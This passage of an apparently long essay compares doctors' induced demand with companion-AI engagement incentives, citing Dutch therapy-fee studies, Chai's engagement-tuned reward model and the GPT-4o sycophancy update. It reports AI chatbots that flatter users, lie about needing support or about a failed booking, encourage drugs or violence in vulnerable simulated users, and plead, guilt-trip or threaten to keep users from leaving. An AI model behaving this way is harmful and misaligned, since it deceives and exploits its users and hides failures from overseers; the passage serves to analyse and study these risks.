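In 2012 and 2013 the Dutch government stopped covering two groups of milder problems, raised what patients had to pay themselves and cut the maximum fees by 5.5%. The number of treatments fell by about a fifth. If therapists prolong treatment to protect their incomes, they would be most likely to do so in this period, especially the self-employed, who had the most to gain.

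*Payment schemes and treatment responses after a demand shock* (Douven, Remmerswaal and Vervliet, 2021) compared what happened with a projection of the trend from 2008 to 2011. The figures for minutes per treatment adjust for changes in patients' diagnosis, severity, age and sex.

| Change from the projected trend, 2012–2013 | Self-employed, stepped fee | Institutions, annual budget |
|---|---|---|
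| Number of treatments | −29.9% | −19.3% |
| Total minutes of treatment | −21.0% | −9.6% |
| Minutes per treatment | +2.1% | +7.9% |
| Patients' improvement during treatment | No clear change | No clear change |

The self-employed therapists prolonged treatment by only 2.1%. The increase is probably not zero, since the margin of error runs from 0.4 to 3.7%, but it is tiny compared with the loss of patients, and the fee they could claim per treatment rose by only about 1%. *Treatment responses of mental health care providers after a demand shock* (Douven, Remmerswaal and Vervliet, 2019), an earlier version of the study, found a small increase among the least altruistic therapists and attributes it to lost income.

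The stepped fee seems to have discouraged therapists from prolonging treatment further. Those who cared about money were already finishing just after a threshold, so to earn more from a depressed patient at 800 minutes, they would have had to continue to 1,800. At the earlier fees, that meant almost 17 more hours of therapy for €1,653, or about €99 an hour. A therapist without enough patients might have welcomed the work. But so few continued that even therapists who timed their treatments for money were probably unwilling to more than double a treatment for it.

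The institutions did prolong treatment, by about 8%, although their staff earned the same salary however long a patient stayed. Before 2012, adults waited about five weeks for a first appointment and another five for treatment to start. When the number of patients fell by a fifth, therapists gave the spare time to those who remained. Douven and colleagues think that most therapists sincerely expected the extra time to help. They can't rule out that managers wanted to keep their budgets. But no large budget cuts followed, and the institutions that lost the most patients didn't prolong treatment more than the others.

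Although treatment lasted longer, patients improved by the same amount as before on the only measure available, therapists' ratings of symptoms and functioning on a standard scale at the start and end of treatment. This suggests overtreatment but doesn't prove it, because a single score can miss things that patients value. The study also had no comparison group unaffected by the reforms, so its estimates depend on the projected trend. The patients who remained were also sicker on average, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated increase in treatment time from 12.2% to 7.9%. If the records didn't capture the full difference in severity, the longer treatments may have been necessary, and the same improvement in sicker patients would be a modest success. Douven and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the same adjustments eliminated most of the increase among self-employed therapists.

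In the Netherlands, the therapists who were losing income barely changed what they did, while those whose pay was secure gave more treatment than patients seem to have benefited from. This is the reverse of what we would expect if people prolonged treatment when they profited from it and didn't when they were on a salary. The extra treatment is an example of Roemer's law, with therapists' hours in place of hospital beds. The institutions didn't induce demand by McGuire's definition if their therapists believed they were helping. But patients still got more treatment than they would have chosen if informed, provided the outcome scores can be trusted.

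A company that makes companion chatbots could go wrong in the same way. Its staff may sincerely believe that more conversation helps lonely people, and a chatbot, unlike a therapist, is always available. Removing the financial reward for long use wouldn't correct that belief if it were mistaken.

### How large the effect is, and whether anyone has proved it

Economists still argue over whether induced demand is proven, partly because the claim has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that payment changes how much care doctors give. The trials, the fee studies and the Dutch spikes leave little doubt about that, and Dutch family doctors also provided more services after moving from capitation to fee-for-service. The strong version is that doctors knowingly push patients into care that isn't in the patients' interest. No study here observed what doctors believed, so the case for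 the strong version rests on results that are hard to explain otherwise. For example, surgeons operated more after a fee cut, and hospital finances affected ordinary mothers but not mothers who were doctors.

Johnson concludes that the evidence rules out the idea that doctors are perfectly selfless and supports inducement as one way they affect how much care people get. She thinks no one can yet say how much inducement matters to the economy as a whole, because its effect probably varies by specialty, type of patient and even between treatments for the same patient. That seems right, and a single figure for the effect of payment would mean little.

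Medicare's planners have still had to estimate how much of the loss from a fee cut doctors will make up by doing more or costlier work. According to *Doctors sometimes compensate for Medicare fee cuts by increasing volume*, a US government summary of Yip's study, the program at first assumed half. Yip's estimate for bypass surgeons was higher, at 70%. The actuaries at CMS, the agency that now runs Medicare, later recommended assuming 30%, so a cut that would save $100 million if doctors changed nothing would be expected to save $70 million. They also thought the response might have weakened over time, possibly because Medicare had changed how it pays.

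Under the Dutch stepped fee, stretched treatments added only 20 to 26 minutes, or about 2%, to the average course of therapy, so few patients would have noticed. But because each stretched treatment moved up a whole step, they added 7 to 9% to the insurer's costs. The savings from shorter treatment on the flat steps were smaller than this increase.

The stepped fee may still have been better than what it replaced. Before 2008, self-employed Dutch therapists earned a fee for every visit, so each additional visit raised their pay, not just those that crossed a threshold. Douven and colleagues had no records from those years, so nobody knows how long therapists kept patients in treatment then.

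## Does the medical comparison carry over to companion AI?

The comparison holds only in part. A doctor paid per visit and a companion company both gain when people come back, and neither patients nor users can easily tell how much use would be best. But the doctor recommends each visit and an insurer usually pays for it, while companion companies mostly sell monthly access to people who decide for themselves when to talk.

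| Feature | Doctor paid per visit | Companion AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more | The doctor, about the illness and the treatment | The user, about how a conversation felt; the company, about what months of use do to people, if it checks |
| Who decides the amount | Mostly the doctor | The user, message by message |
| Who pays | Mostly an insurer | The user, an advertiser or nobody |
| What one more unit earns | A fee | Nothing directly from a subscriber; a little from ads or credits |
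| What one more unit costs | The doctor's time | A little computing |
| Professional duty | A license and a code of ethics | No equivalent |
| Reputation | Patients and colleagues may notice overtreatment | Conversations are private, but users complain in public |

### What users know

The patients Arrow describes can't learn from experience because few people get the same severe illness repeatedly. But a companion user may have hundreds of conversations in a year and soon learns whether they are comforting. Nobody diagnoses the user or prescribes how many conversations to have, and a bored user can close the app.

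Users can judge afterwards whether a companion comforted them on a given evening. It's much harder for them to judge its effect on their friendships over a year, because they would need to know how the year would have gone without it. A company could estimate that effect by comparing thousands of users, but a single user can't make that comparison.

A chatbot can also come close to giving a diagnosis by telling people that they seem to need support. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models a chatbot that can detect when its user needs support and benefits whenever the user talks. Suppose the user needs support on 30 evenings out of 100, can't tell which, and will talk only if the chance of needing support is at least half. The chatbot gets the most conversations by saying "you need support" on all 30 of those evenings and on 30 of the other 70. The message is then true half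 the time, which is just often enough for the user to talk on all 60 evenings.

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the lies leave the user no worse off, but they compare the lying chatbot with one that tells the user nothing. Without any message, the user never talks, which is the right choice on 70 evenings. The user is also right on 70 evenings with the lying chatbot, but would be right on 100 with an honest one. The lying chatbot therefore harms its user by the standard in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), which counts people as harmed if they are worse off than they would be without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one.

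Users' knowledge of their own moods limits how much the chatbot can lie. If a user's own sense of needing support is right 75% of the time, the chatbot can send only 10 false messages instead of 30, because with any more, its messages would not convince a user who feels fine. This protection may be weaker for someone who discusses their moods mainly with the chatbot.

### What another conversation is worth to the company

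Companion apps earn very little from an extra hour of conversation. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) cites an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that they make about three cents per hour of use. Even at 93 minutes a day, the high figure for Character.AI, that comes to about $1.40 per user a month. Ark Invest thought advertising could raise hourly revenue fivefold, to 15 cents. By comparison, a Dutch therapist working towards the next payment threshold could earn about €99 for an hour.

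Most users don't pay. The analyst firm Sacra, in *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, puts the company's recurring revenue at about $30 million a year in July 2025 and its main subscription at $9.99 a month, which is equivalent to about 250,000 subscribers paying full price. The chipmaker AMD, a supplier, reports in *Character.AI cuts its serving costs by 50%* that the service handles over a billion queries a day. If both figures are roughly right, Character.AI earns less than a hundredth of a cent per query, so it has good reason to want shorter conversations.

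A subscription therefore looks like capitation, under which doctors tend to provide less. The company earns nothing directly from an extra message, but companion subscribers can cancel every month, so it can still profit from longer conversations if they keep people subscribed. In the earlier churn example, a subscriber who brings in a margin of $10 a month is worth $50 if 80% of subscribers stay from each month to the next. Raising monthly retention to 85% lifts this to 10/0.15, or about $67. At that retention, a subscriber would still be worth $50 if the monthly margin fell to $7.50, so the company could spend up to $2.50 more on computing per subscriber each month without being worse off.

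The company earns the same from a customer who stays, whatever the reason. Suppose that a quarter of the 20% who cancel each month do so because they are better and no longer need the companion. Keeping all of them would raise retention to 85% and gain the company $17 per user. Fixing the faults that drive away an equal number of dissatisfied customers would have the same effect. Muldoon and Parke call this conflict between profit and users' recovery the "engagement-wellbeing paradox".

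People who subscribe to a companion spend their own money, while insured patients spend someone else's, so subscribers have more reason to think before signing up. Once they have paid for the month, however, another hour adds nothing to their bill, much like another visit for a fully insured patient. Users of free chatbots pay nothing at all. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) describes how ChatGPT introduced ads in February 2026 and let users avoid them by paying or by accepting fewer free messages a day. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

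Ad income can also benefit users. In Ji and colleagues' model, better answers make the ads beside them more valuable, so a company may offer a useful service to people it would otherwise not serve. Some of the extra use would then come from a better product rather than from induced demand.

### Duty, reputation and leaving

Patients trust doctors partly because doctors are licensed and bound by medical ethics. Replika's promise of a companion who is "always on your side" invites similar trust, but no profession enforces that promise. Users may even be less guarded than patients, since few people expect a friend to have a financial interest in the friendship.

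Therapy normally has an end that both parties expect. Knox and colleagues point out that AI companions have no such end, and that some Replika users report feeling guilty at the thought of deleting or neglecting theirs. Designers could give them one. In some versions of the Tamagotchi, a digital pet popular with children in the 1990s, the pet grew up, found a partner and left home.

Reputation restrains companion companies to some extent, since users discuss them online and journalists read those discussions. But a bad reputation matters less if customers find it hard to leave. A patient can take medical records to another doctor, whereas a companion company controls the memory and the model on which the relationship depends. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companions, quotes a user who could have recreated a character on another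 service but felt that it would not be the same companion. When Replika briefly removed erotic role-play in early 2023, some users were so distressed that moderators of Reddit forums posted suicide-prevention information, according to Muldoon and Parke. This distress shows how attached the users were, but not whether the attachment had been bad for them before the change.

### Cheap persuasion, tested on millions

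The medical comparison probably understates the risk from easy persuasion. In the earlier model of doctor visits, a doctor stopped recommending extra visits once persuading the patient took too much effort. A chatbot needs about as much computation to write a sentence that makes someone stay as to write any other sentence. A companion with a memory can also mention a user's divorce or sick parent, and it can do this for every user at once.

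Companies can also find out which sentences bring users back. Suppose a doctor tries two ways of ending an appointment, on 100 patients each, and about 80% come back. The two groups will typically differ by almost six percentage points by chance, so the doctor wouldn't notice if one phrase raised returns by one point. For a company with a million users in each group, the typical chance difference is about 0.06 points, and a one-point increase is obvious. *Attention is all they need* (2024) quotes the psychologist Adam Alter, who describes technology designers running "thousands of tests with millions of users" to find what holds people's attention.

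### Inducement that nobody intended

A product can acquire a manipulative tactic that no designer thought of or noticed, if training or testing favors whatever keeps people talking.

Something similar happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, although the signal was users' approval rather than the time they spent. An update to the GPT-4o model caused it to flatter people, validate their doubts and reinforce their negative emotions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but no pre-launch test measured flattery. OpenAI released the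 update and began to withdraw it three days later.

The episode shows that a company can select harmful behavior by accident when test results are favorable, even if its own written rules discourage that behavior. It doesn't show that flattery made anyone use ChatGPT more. Designers of companion apps may also select harmful behavior by accident. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) suggests that humanlike cues, such as a chatbot's talk of shared love, have become so normal in the industry that designers may not see them as an ethical problem.

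Under McGuire's definition, a doctor induces demand by acting against what the doctor believes is best for the patient. This is hard to apply to companion AI, because a training algorithm has no beliefs about what is best for a user, and the company's staff may have none about a tactic they don't know their product uses. Taken literally, the definition would exclude many cases in which a chatbot talks people into use they would be better off without.

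The behavior could instead count as inducement once the company learns of it and decides to keep it. That seems a fair test of blame, and OpenAI's withdrawal of the update would count in the company's favor. But this test rewards companies for not investigating. Informed demand is the better standard for judging the effect on users, because it doesn't depend on what anyone at the company believed.

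Even a well-meaning company may push use above informed demand. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that company incentives are not the only problem with engagement. People have inconsistent preferences and often do things they wish they didn't, so a company that sincerely wants to please its users will misjudge what they want if it infers this from their behavior. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit.

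### When use creates a wish for more use

The medical model assumes that patients' needs don't depend on how much care they have already had. This is reasonable for surgery, since having an operation rarely makes people want another, but less so for companionship, where one conversation may make a person want more.

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) is the standard economic treatment of such habits. In its model, past use builds up a stock that gradually fades, and a person is potentially addicted to something if using more of it now leads them to use more later. By this definition, people can be addicted to music, religion, jogging or other people. An addiction is harmful if accumulated past use lowers a person's well-being or earnings, and beneficial if it raises them. Harmful addictions involve tolerance, which means the same amount gives less satisfaction after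 heavier past use.

The following small model, a simplified illustration and not an estimate, shows what a habit does to demand. Let *S* be the habit stock at the start of a week and *x* the hours a person spends with a companion that week. The next week's stock *S*′ and this week's use are

*S*′ = (1 − *d*)*S* + *x*

*x* = *n* + *kS* + *i*

Here *d* is the share of the stock that fades each week, *n* is the person's underlying need for company, *k* is the strength of the habit, and *i* is inducement, the extra use that the product's tactics bring about. In a steady state the stock no longer changes, so *S* = *x*/*d*. Putting this into the second equation gives

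*x* = *d*(*n* + *i*)/(*d* − *k*)

With *d* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.25, the steady level of use is twice the sum of need and inducement.

| Case | Need (*n*) | Inducement (*i*) | Steady use, hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Inducement | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Relief | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Relief and inducement | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Deeper need | 1.2 | 0 | 2.4 |

An inducement of 0.2 hours eventually adds 0.4 hours of use, because the habit doubles it. Use rises from 2.0 to 2.2 hours in the first week, to 2.25 in the second and to about 2.29 in the third, so a company that tests a new tactic for one week sees only half of its eventual effect. If *k* is at least as large as *d*, use never levels off and grows until the person runs out of time.

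Relief works in the opposite direction. If the companion helps someone make friends or feel calmer alone, *n* falls from 1.0 to 0.8 and use eventually falls to 1.6 hours. A product that relieves loneliness therefore reduces demand for itself, unless something else makes up the difference. In the fourth case, inducement makes up exactly the difference, and use stays at two hours although the person's need has fallen by a fifth. In the last case, the need has deepened, perhaps because the companion has displaced friends or because of an unrelated bereavement. Total use is the same as in the case of inducement, so we can't tell from hours alone which has happened.

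Becker and Murphy's full model allows habits that strengthen at some levels of use and weaken at others, so a temporary shock can have a permanent effect. Someone who would normally drift back to no use may build up enough of a habit during a period of stress to settle at a high level instead. Their example is American soldiers who took drugs in Vietnam. Most stopped after coming home, but many did not. Becker and Murphy also name divorce and unemployment as events that can start an addiction, and people who turn to companion AI at such a time could become dependent in the same way.

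The model also predicts that people will tend either to abstain from a highly addictive good or to use a lot of it, so few will regularly use small amounts. Becker and Murphy consider this true of cigarettes and cocaine but less so of alcohol. Emotional use of AI so far looks more like alcohol. In Kirk and colleagues' British survey, a third of adults had turned to AI for company or support within a year, but only 8% did so weekly. Many of them may just have been trying something new.

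Becker and Murphy also defend habitual use, arguing that people often become addicted because they are unhappy and would be unhappier still without the thing they are addicted to. They assume that consumers take a habit's future consequences into account. Gruber and Köszegi (2001) point out in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* that, if this is right, the government has a reason to restrict an addictive product only when it harms other people. They found earlier tests of the theory fragile, but their own test did show smokers cutting back after a tax increase was announced and before it took effect.

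But people can only take account of harms they know about. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that, 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, cigarette consumption per person was 34% lower than it would have been without the report. They present this as evidence that smokers think about the future. It also suggests how much more people had been smoking than they would have if they had known the risks. Companion users have no comparable body of evidence, so their willingness to keep paying is a poor guide to what they would choose if they had it.

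### Companies that choose how addictive to be

In Becker and Murphy's theory, nobody designs the habit. Ichihashi and Kim's *Addictive Platforms* (2022) adds companies that choose how addictive to make a free service and earn more the longer people use it. They define a more addictive service as one that gives people less benefit from joining but makes each extra minute more tempting once they have joined. In their model, users can see how addictive a service is before they join, and refuse to join if it would leave them worse off.

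In one of their examples, a user who spends *a* units of time on a service with addictiveness *z* gets a net benefit of

1 − *e*^(−(*a* − *z*)) − 0.5*a*

The last term is the value of the time given up. The user does best at *a* = *z* + 0.69. With no addictiveness, the user spends 0.69 units of time and gets a benefit of 0.15. Each increase in *z* adds to the time and reduces the benefit. A company without competitors raises *z* to about 0.31, and the user then spends 1.00 unit of time, 44% more than with no addictiveness, and gets no benefit.

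The user in this example never ends up worse off than someone who stayed away, because anyone who expected to be worse off would not join. New companion users lack this protection because they can hardly know how attached they will become. However, Ichihashi and Kim say their model doesn't suit people who can join a service and then use it cautiously, as many companion users may well do.

Competition can help or harm users, depending on how much spare time they have. If they have plenty, a second company gives them an alternative, and both companies have to offer a better service. If their time is already full, each company can grow only by taking time from the other, which rewards whichever is more addictive. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) contains a similar example, in which Instagram's best response to more addictive rivals is to become more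 addictive itself. Companions compete for people's time with games and social media as well as with one another, which suggests that competition will make them more addictive for busy people. For an isolated person with many empty hours, competition may be more likely to improve the service.

Ichihashi and Kim find that companies don't make their services addictive if they charge a fixed price and earn nothing from the time people spend. This doesn't guarantee that users do better overall, because a company without competitors can set its price high enough to capture the whole benefit. The result is also less reassuring for companion subscriptions, because people in the model pay once, before they start using the service. A companion subscriber pays again each month, and by the second payment the first month's conversations may already have created a habit.

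## What does training for engagement do to a companion's behaviour?

The best-documented case of a company tuning a companion for engagement is an experiment by Chai Research, which makes the Chai app. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used records of past conversations to pick replies that would keep people talking.

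### How Chai tuned its chatbot

Chai started with GPT-J, a freely available language model, and trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it dull. Rather than pay people to rate its replies, the team used a cheaper signal, whether the user kept talking. In the version that worked best, a reply counted as a success only if the user sent at least two more messages after it.

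The team used these labels to train a reward model, which scored a chatbot's replies by estimating how likely the user was to continue the conversation after each one. The chatbot itself stayed the same, but it produced four possible replies to each message, and the app showed the user only the one with the highest score.

Choosing among four replies can still greatly change what users see. Suppose a chatbot ends 30% of its replies with a question, and the reward model always scores those replies highest. The chance that none of the four candidates ends with a question is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so users get a question 76% of the time. Likewise, if the reward model scored sulky replies highest and 2% of the chatbot's replies were sulky, users would see a sulky reply about 8% of the time, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

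The team tested the system by randomly splitting users into groups with and without the reward model. They first compared conversation lengths over at least twelve hours. When a version did well, they followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days to measure retention.

The paper's abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in the main text is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different version of GPT-J. Retention on day 30 rose by 30%. These are relative changes, so if 10 out of 100 new users would have been active on day 30 without the reward model, 13 would be active with it. The team assumed that people who keep talking are enjoying themselves, and didn't measure whether the additional users who stayed were any happier or less lonely.

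### Better replies or stickier ones?

Part of the experiment supports that assumption. Chai's users can ask the chatbot for another reply if they dislike the first, so the team also trained a reward model to avoid replies that users would reject. They compared three reward models over thirty days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in replies rejected | Change in day-30 retention |
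|---|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user won't reject the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Avoiding replies that people disliked hardly lengthened conversations, but it raised retention twice as much as predicting whether people would keep talking. The simplest explanation is that people came back because the chatbot disappointed them less often. When the team delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and few people would call a prompt reply manipulative. Engagement can therefore rise because the product is better, just as patients may visit a doctor more often because the doctor spends more time with them.

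This explanation may fit GPT-J better than today's models. GPT-J was weak even by the standards of 2023, so a company could improve it a lot by discarding its worst replies. Current models write far fewer bad replies, so discarding them would help less. A user's acceptance of a reply also doesn't prove that the reply was good for them. For example, someone who complains about a friend and is told that the friend is entirely to blame is unlikely to ask for another answer.

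Irvine and colleagues described their method as a first step. They planned to keep retraining both the chatbot and the reward model on new conversations.

### What repeated training on approval can produce

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what this kind of repeated training might do, but with approval as the reward instead of continued conversation. Other language models played the users and gave each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers retrained the chatbot to write more replies like the ones that had earned a thumbs-up.

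The researchers started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training and almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to do harm when that earned approval. In one setting, it learned to encourage simulated users who were tempted by drugs or violence, because they liked replies that did so. In another, it learned to say that it had booked a trip when the booking had failed with an error the user couldn't see.

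Most real people would object to a therapist who recommended drugs, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users approving of harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible answers.

Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable, and that a harmful reply scores one point more than a sensible one with them and one point less with everyone else. If the chatbot gives the harmful reply to everyone, its average score falls by 0.96. If it gives that reply only to the vulnerable users, the average rises by 0.02. The gain is tiny, but nothing offsets it, so training can teach the chatbot to single out those users.

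A company that looked only at averages would see slightly happier users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored about the same on these tests as before.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved scores on the standard tests but had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of the trip.

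The users were simulated, and the researchers designed the vulnerable ones to reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce a model that identifies and exploits such people if they exist, but not how common they are. Makers of companion apps have some reason to worry about this, since Replika's own research found that its heavy users tended to have serious problems.

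### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI used a similar reward with real people in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company explains that it trains its models on many signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update added users' ratings to these signals and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early conclusion was that together they may have caused the flattery. In a shorter account a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it relied too much on short-term feedback.

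Both accounts leave out how much return visits mattered, though OpenAI does say it looks at usage patterns as well as ratings when it tests a new version on a small group of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the episode for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

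The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the share of users who came back each day or week had become a key measure of ChatGPT's success. Among the candidates for the April update, a version called HH internally did best in tests because people returned to it more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too flattering, but managers released it anyway.

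The newspaper's account and OpenAI's are compatible because they describe different stages. Thumbs-up ratings influenced how OpenAI trained the model, and return visits influenced which version it released. So engagement can shape a chatbot even when a company doesn't train the model on it.

If the newspaper's sources are right, the episode is also evidence that a chatbot's flattery can make people return more often. OpenAI's accounts don't establish this. But the update changed several things at once, and better memory alone might have the same effect.

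The problem began before the April update. According to The Decoder, the older version that OpenAI restored also tended to flatter. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's leaders were already getting strange emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Their newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't show how often such crises happen or how many of them ChatGPT caused.

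Users' complaints helped end the worst of the flattery within days. But users also objected when a later model, GPT-5, seemed cold, and OpenAI gave it a warmer tone. Many people evidently want a friendly chatbot, and it would be wrong to attribute all of that demand to OpenAI.

### What companions do when people say goodbye

If companies select for engagement, the effects should be easiest to see when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined this moment in six popular apps. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now." They ran 200 of these conversations per app, and two people independently judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative.

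They counted six tactics:

- suggesting that the user was leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user would miss
- claiming that the user's departure would hurt the companion
- pressing the user to answer a question
- ignoring the goodbye
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm

Across the five apps that used any of these tactics, 37% of responses contained at least one.

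| App | Manipulative responses to a goodbye | Sources of income at the time |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Ads and paid extras |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Ads and paid extras |
| Replika | 31.0% | Paid extras |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | Paid extras |
| Chai | 13.5% | Ads and paid extras |
| Flourish | 0% | No ads or paid extras |

Flourish is a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit. Its result shows that a companion can let people leave without trying to keep them. This fits the theory that incentives matter, but Flourish is a single app that differs from the others in many ways. Among the other apps, the source of income explains little, since apps with ads had both the highest and lowest rates.

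Of the five companies' results, Chai's gives the most reason for caution about inferring a company's training from its chatbot's behaviour. Chai had published a method of training for engagement, yet its chatbot used the tactics at the lowest rate. Chai may have changed its system since 2023. The researchers didn't test what any of the companies had trained for, and they leave open whether the tactics come from training for engagement, from developers' instructions or from some other part of the training.

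A model may also have learned this behaviour from fiction, where characters often beg each other to stay, without being rewarded for it. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, and some of these may be possessive because their fans like them that way. The definition of manipulation was also broad. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, but a friend might well say "You're leaving already?" without meaning to manipulate. Physical restraint appeared in about 5% of all responses from the five apps.

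Many conversations end without a goodbye. In three sets of real conversations with other chatbots and Flourish, De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in 12 to 23% of them. If users of the five apps did so equally often, they would encounter one of these tactics in roughly 4 to 9% of their conversations. People who talk longest would encounter them more often, because they were the most likely to say goodbye.

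### Whether the tactics work

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies keep people talking. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

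| Response to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper's figure of up to 14 times more messages comes from cases where the companion promised "one more thing", though this kept people chatting for only another 82 seconds. The multiple is so large partly because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral farewell.

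People who kept talking after this reply did so out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, those who got it were more curious than those who got a neutral reply, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than the others did. The reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to require much of a bond.

Many of the extra messages were attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people replied to a companion's manipulative farewell, and in three-quarters of them the person said again that they were going. Some were annoyed, and many were being polite. Chai's original rule would count a plea to stay as a success if the user sent two irritated messages before closing the app. A reward model trained on such labels would learn to give these pleas high scores.

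Pleading may lose the company money, though. It kept people 26 seconds longer than a neutral farewell did, which is worth about a fiftieth of a cent at the three cents per hour of use that Ark Invest estimated for companion apps. In the earlier churn example, a subscriber who paid $10 a month and had a 20% chance of canceling each month was worth $50. If pleading raised that chance to 21%, the subscriber would be worth $47.62, and the company would need about 11,000 goodbyes to earn back the $2.38 difference. People who say they would quit an imaginary app may not quit a real one, but even a small rise in cancellations would lose the company more than the extra seconds earn.

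A company that tests its goodbyes for day-30 retention would therefore probably drop the pleading. It would have less reason to drop "one more thing", which kept people longest and didn't make them more likely to want to quit. Selecting for retention may remove the tactics users resent and leave the ones they don't notice, much as filtering in Williams and colleagues' experiment replaced lies with subtler steering. But people might tire of the same tactic after a week, and these experiments tested it only once per person.

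### Companions that ask for care

Pleading might work better on people who have known a companion for months. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that people have separate motives for seeking comfort and giving it, and that companions can appeal to both. A user has two reasons to stay with a companion that seems distressed, because leaving would mean losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to need help. Pets appeal to both motives too, but they can't tell their owners that they will be miserable if left alone.

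These appeals are a form of relationship-seeking, behaviour that invites a personal bond, such as claiming to have feelings, confiding in the user or showing attachment. If De Freitas is right, the appeals should be better at getting people to stay as attachment grows. No one has tested this prediction. In the 2025 experiment, guilt didn't explain why people stayed, and the plea "I need you" was the least effective of the five tactics. But participants had known the companion for only fifteen minutes, and few people feel responsible for a stranger's happiness that quickly.

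Interviews with long-term users suggest that some come to feel responsible for their companions. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman said her companion kept asking whether she really loved him, and that she kept swearing she did. When a man told his companion he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life got better. He asked what was worrying it.

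Companion companies can have the same worry about their customers, but we can't tell from the reply whether anything in the training encouraged it. He was using ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not build for romance.

In the most alarming case from the interviews, a companion on Character.AI frightened a woman by threatening to kill itself if she left. Another user had created the character and based it on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so here too the behaviour may have come from something other than training for engagement, in this case the character's description.

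The link to revenue was clearer for a woman whose companion would act angry during arguments and block her. She used up her free daily messages trying to win him back and then had to pay for more. As with fee-for-service, more use meant more revenue, and the quarrel gave her a reason to send more messages. It is unknown whether the company intended this.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are designed to hold on to their users. Their evidence shows how the companions behaved more clearly than it shows why. They recruited partly from people who had posted about their relationships online, and those with dramatic stories may have been more likely to post. Some of the behaviour users described was kind. When one woman said she wanted to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that this might be good for her, though it added that she would always have it.

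### Rewards and reminders

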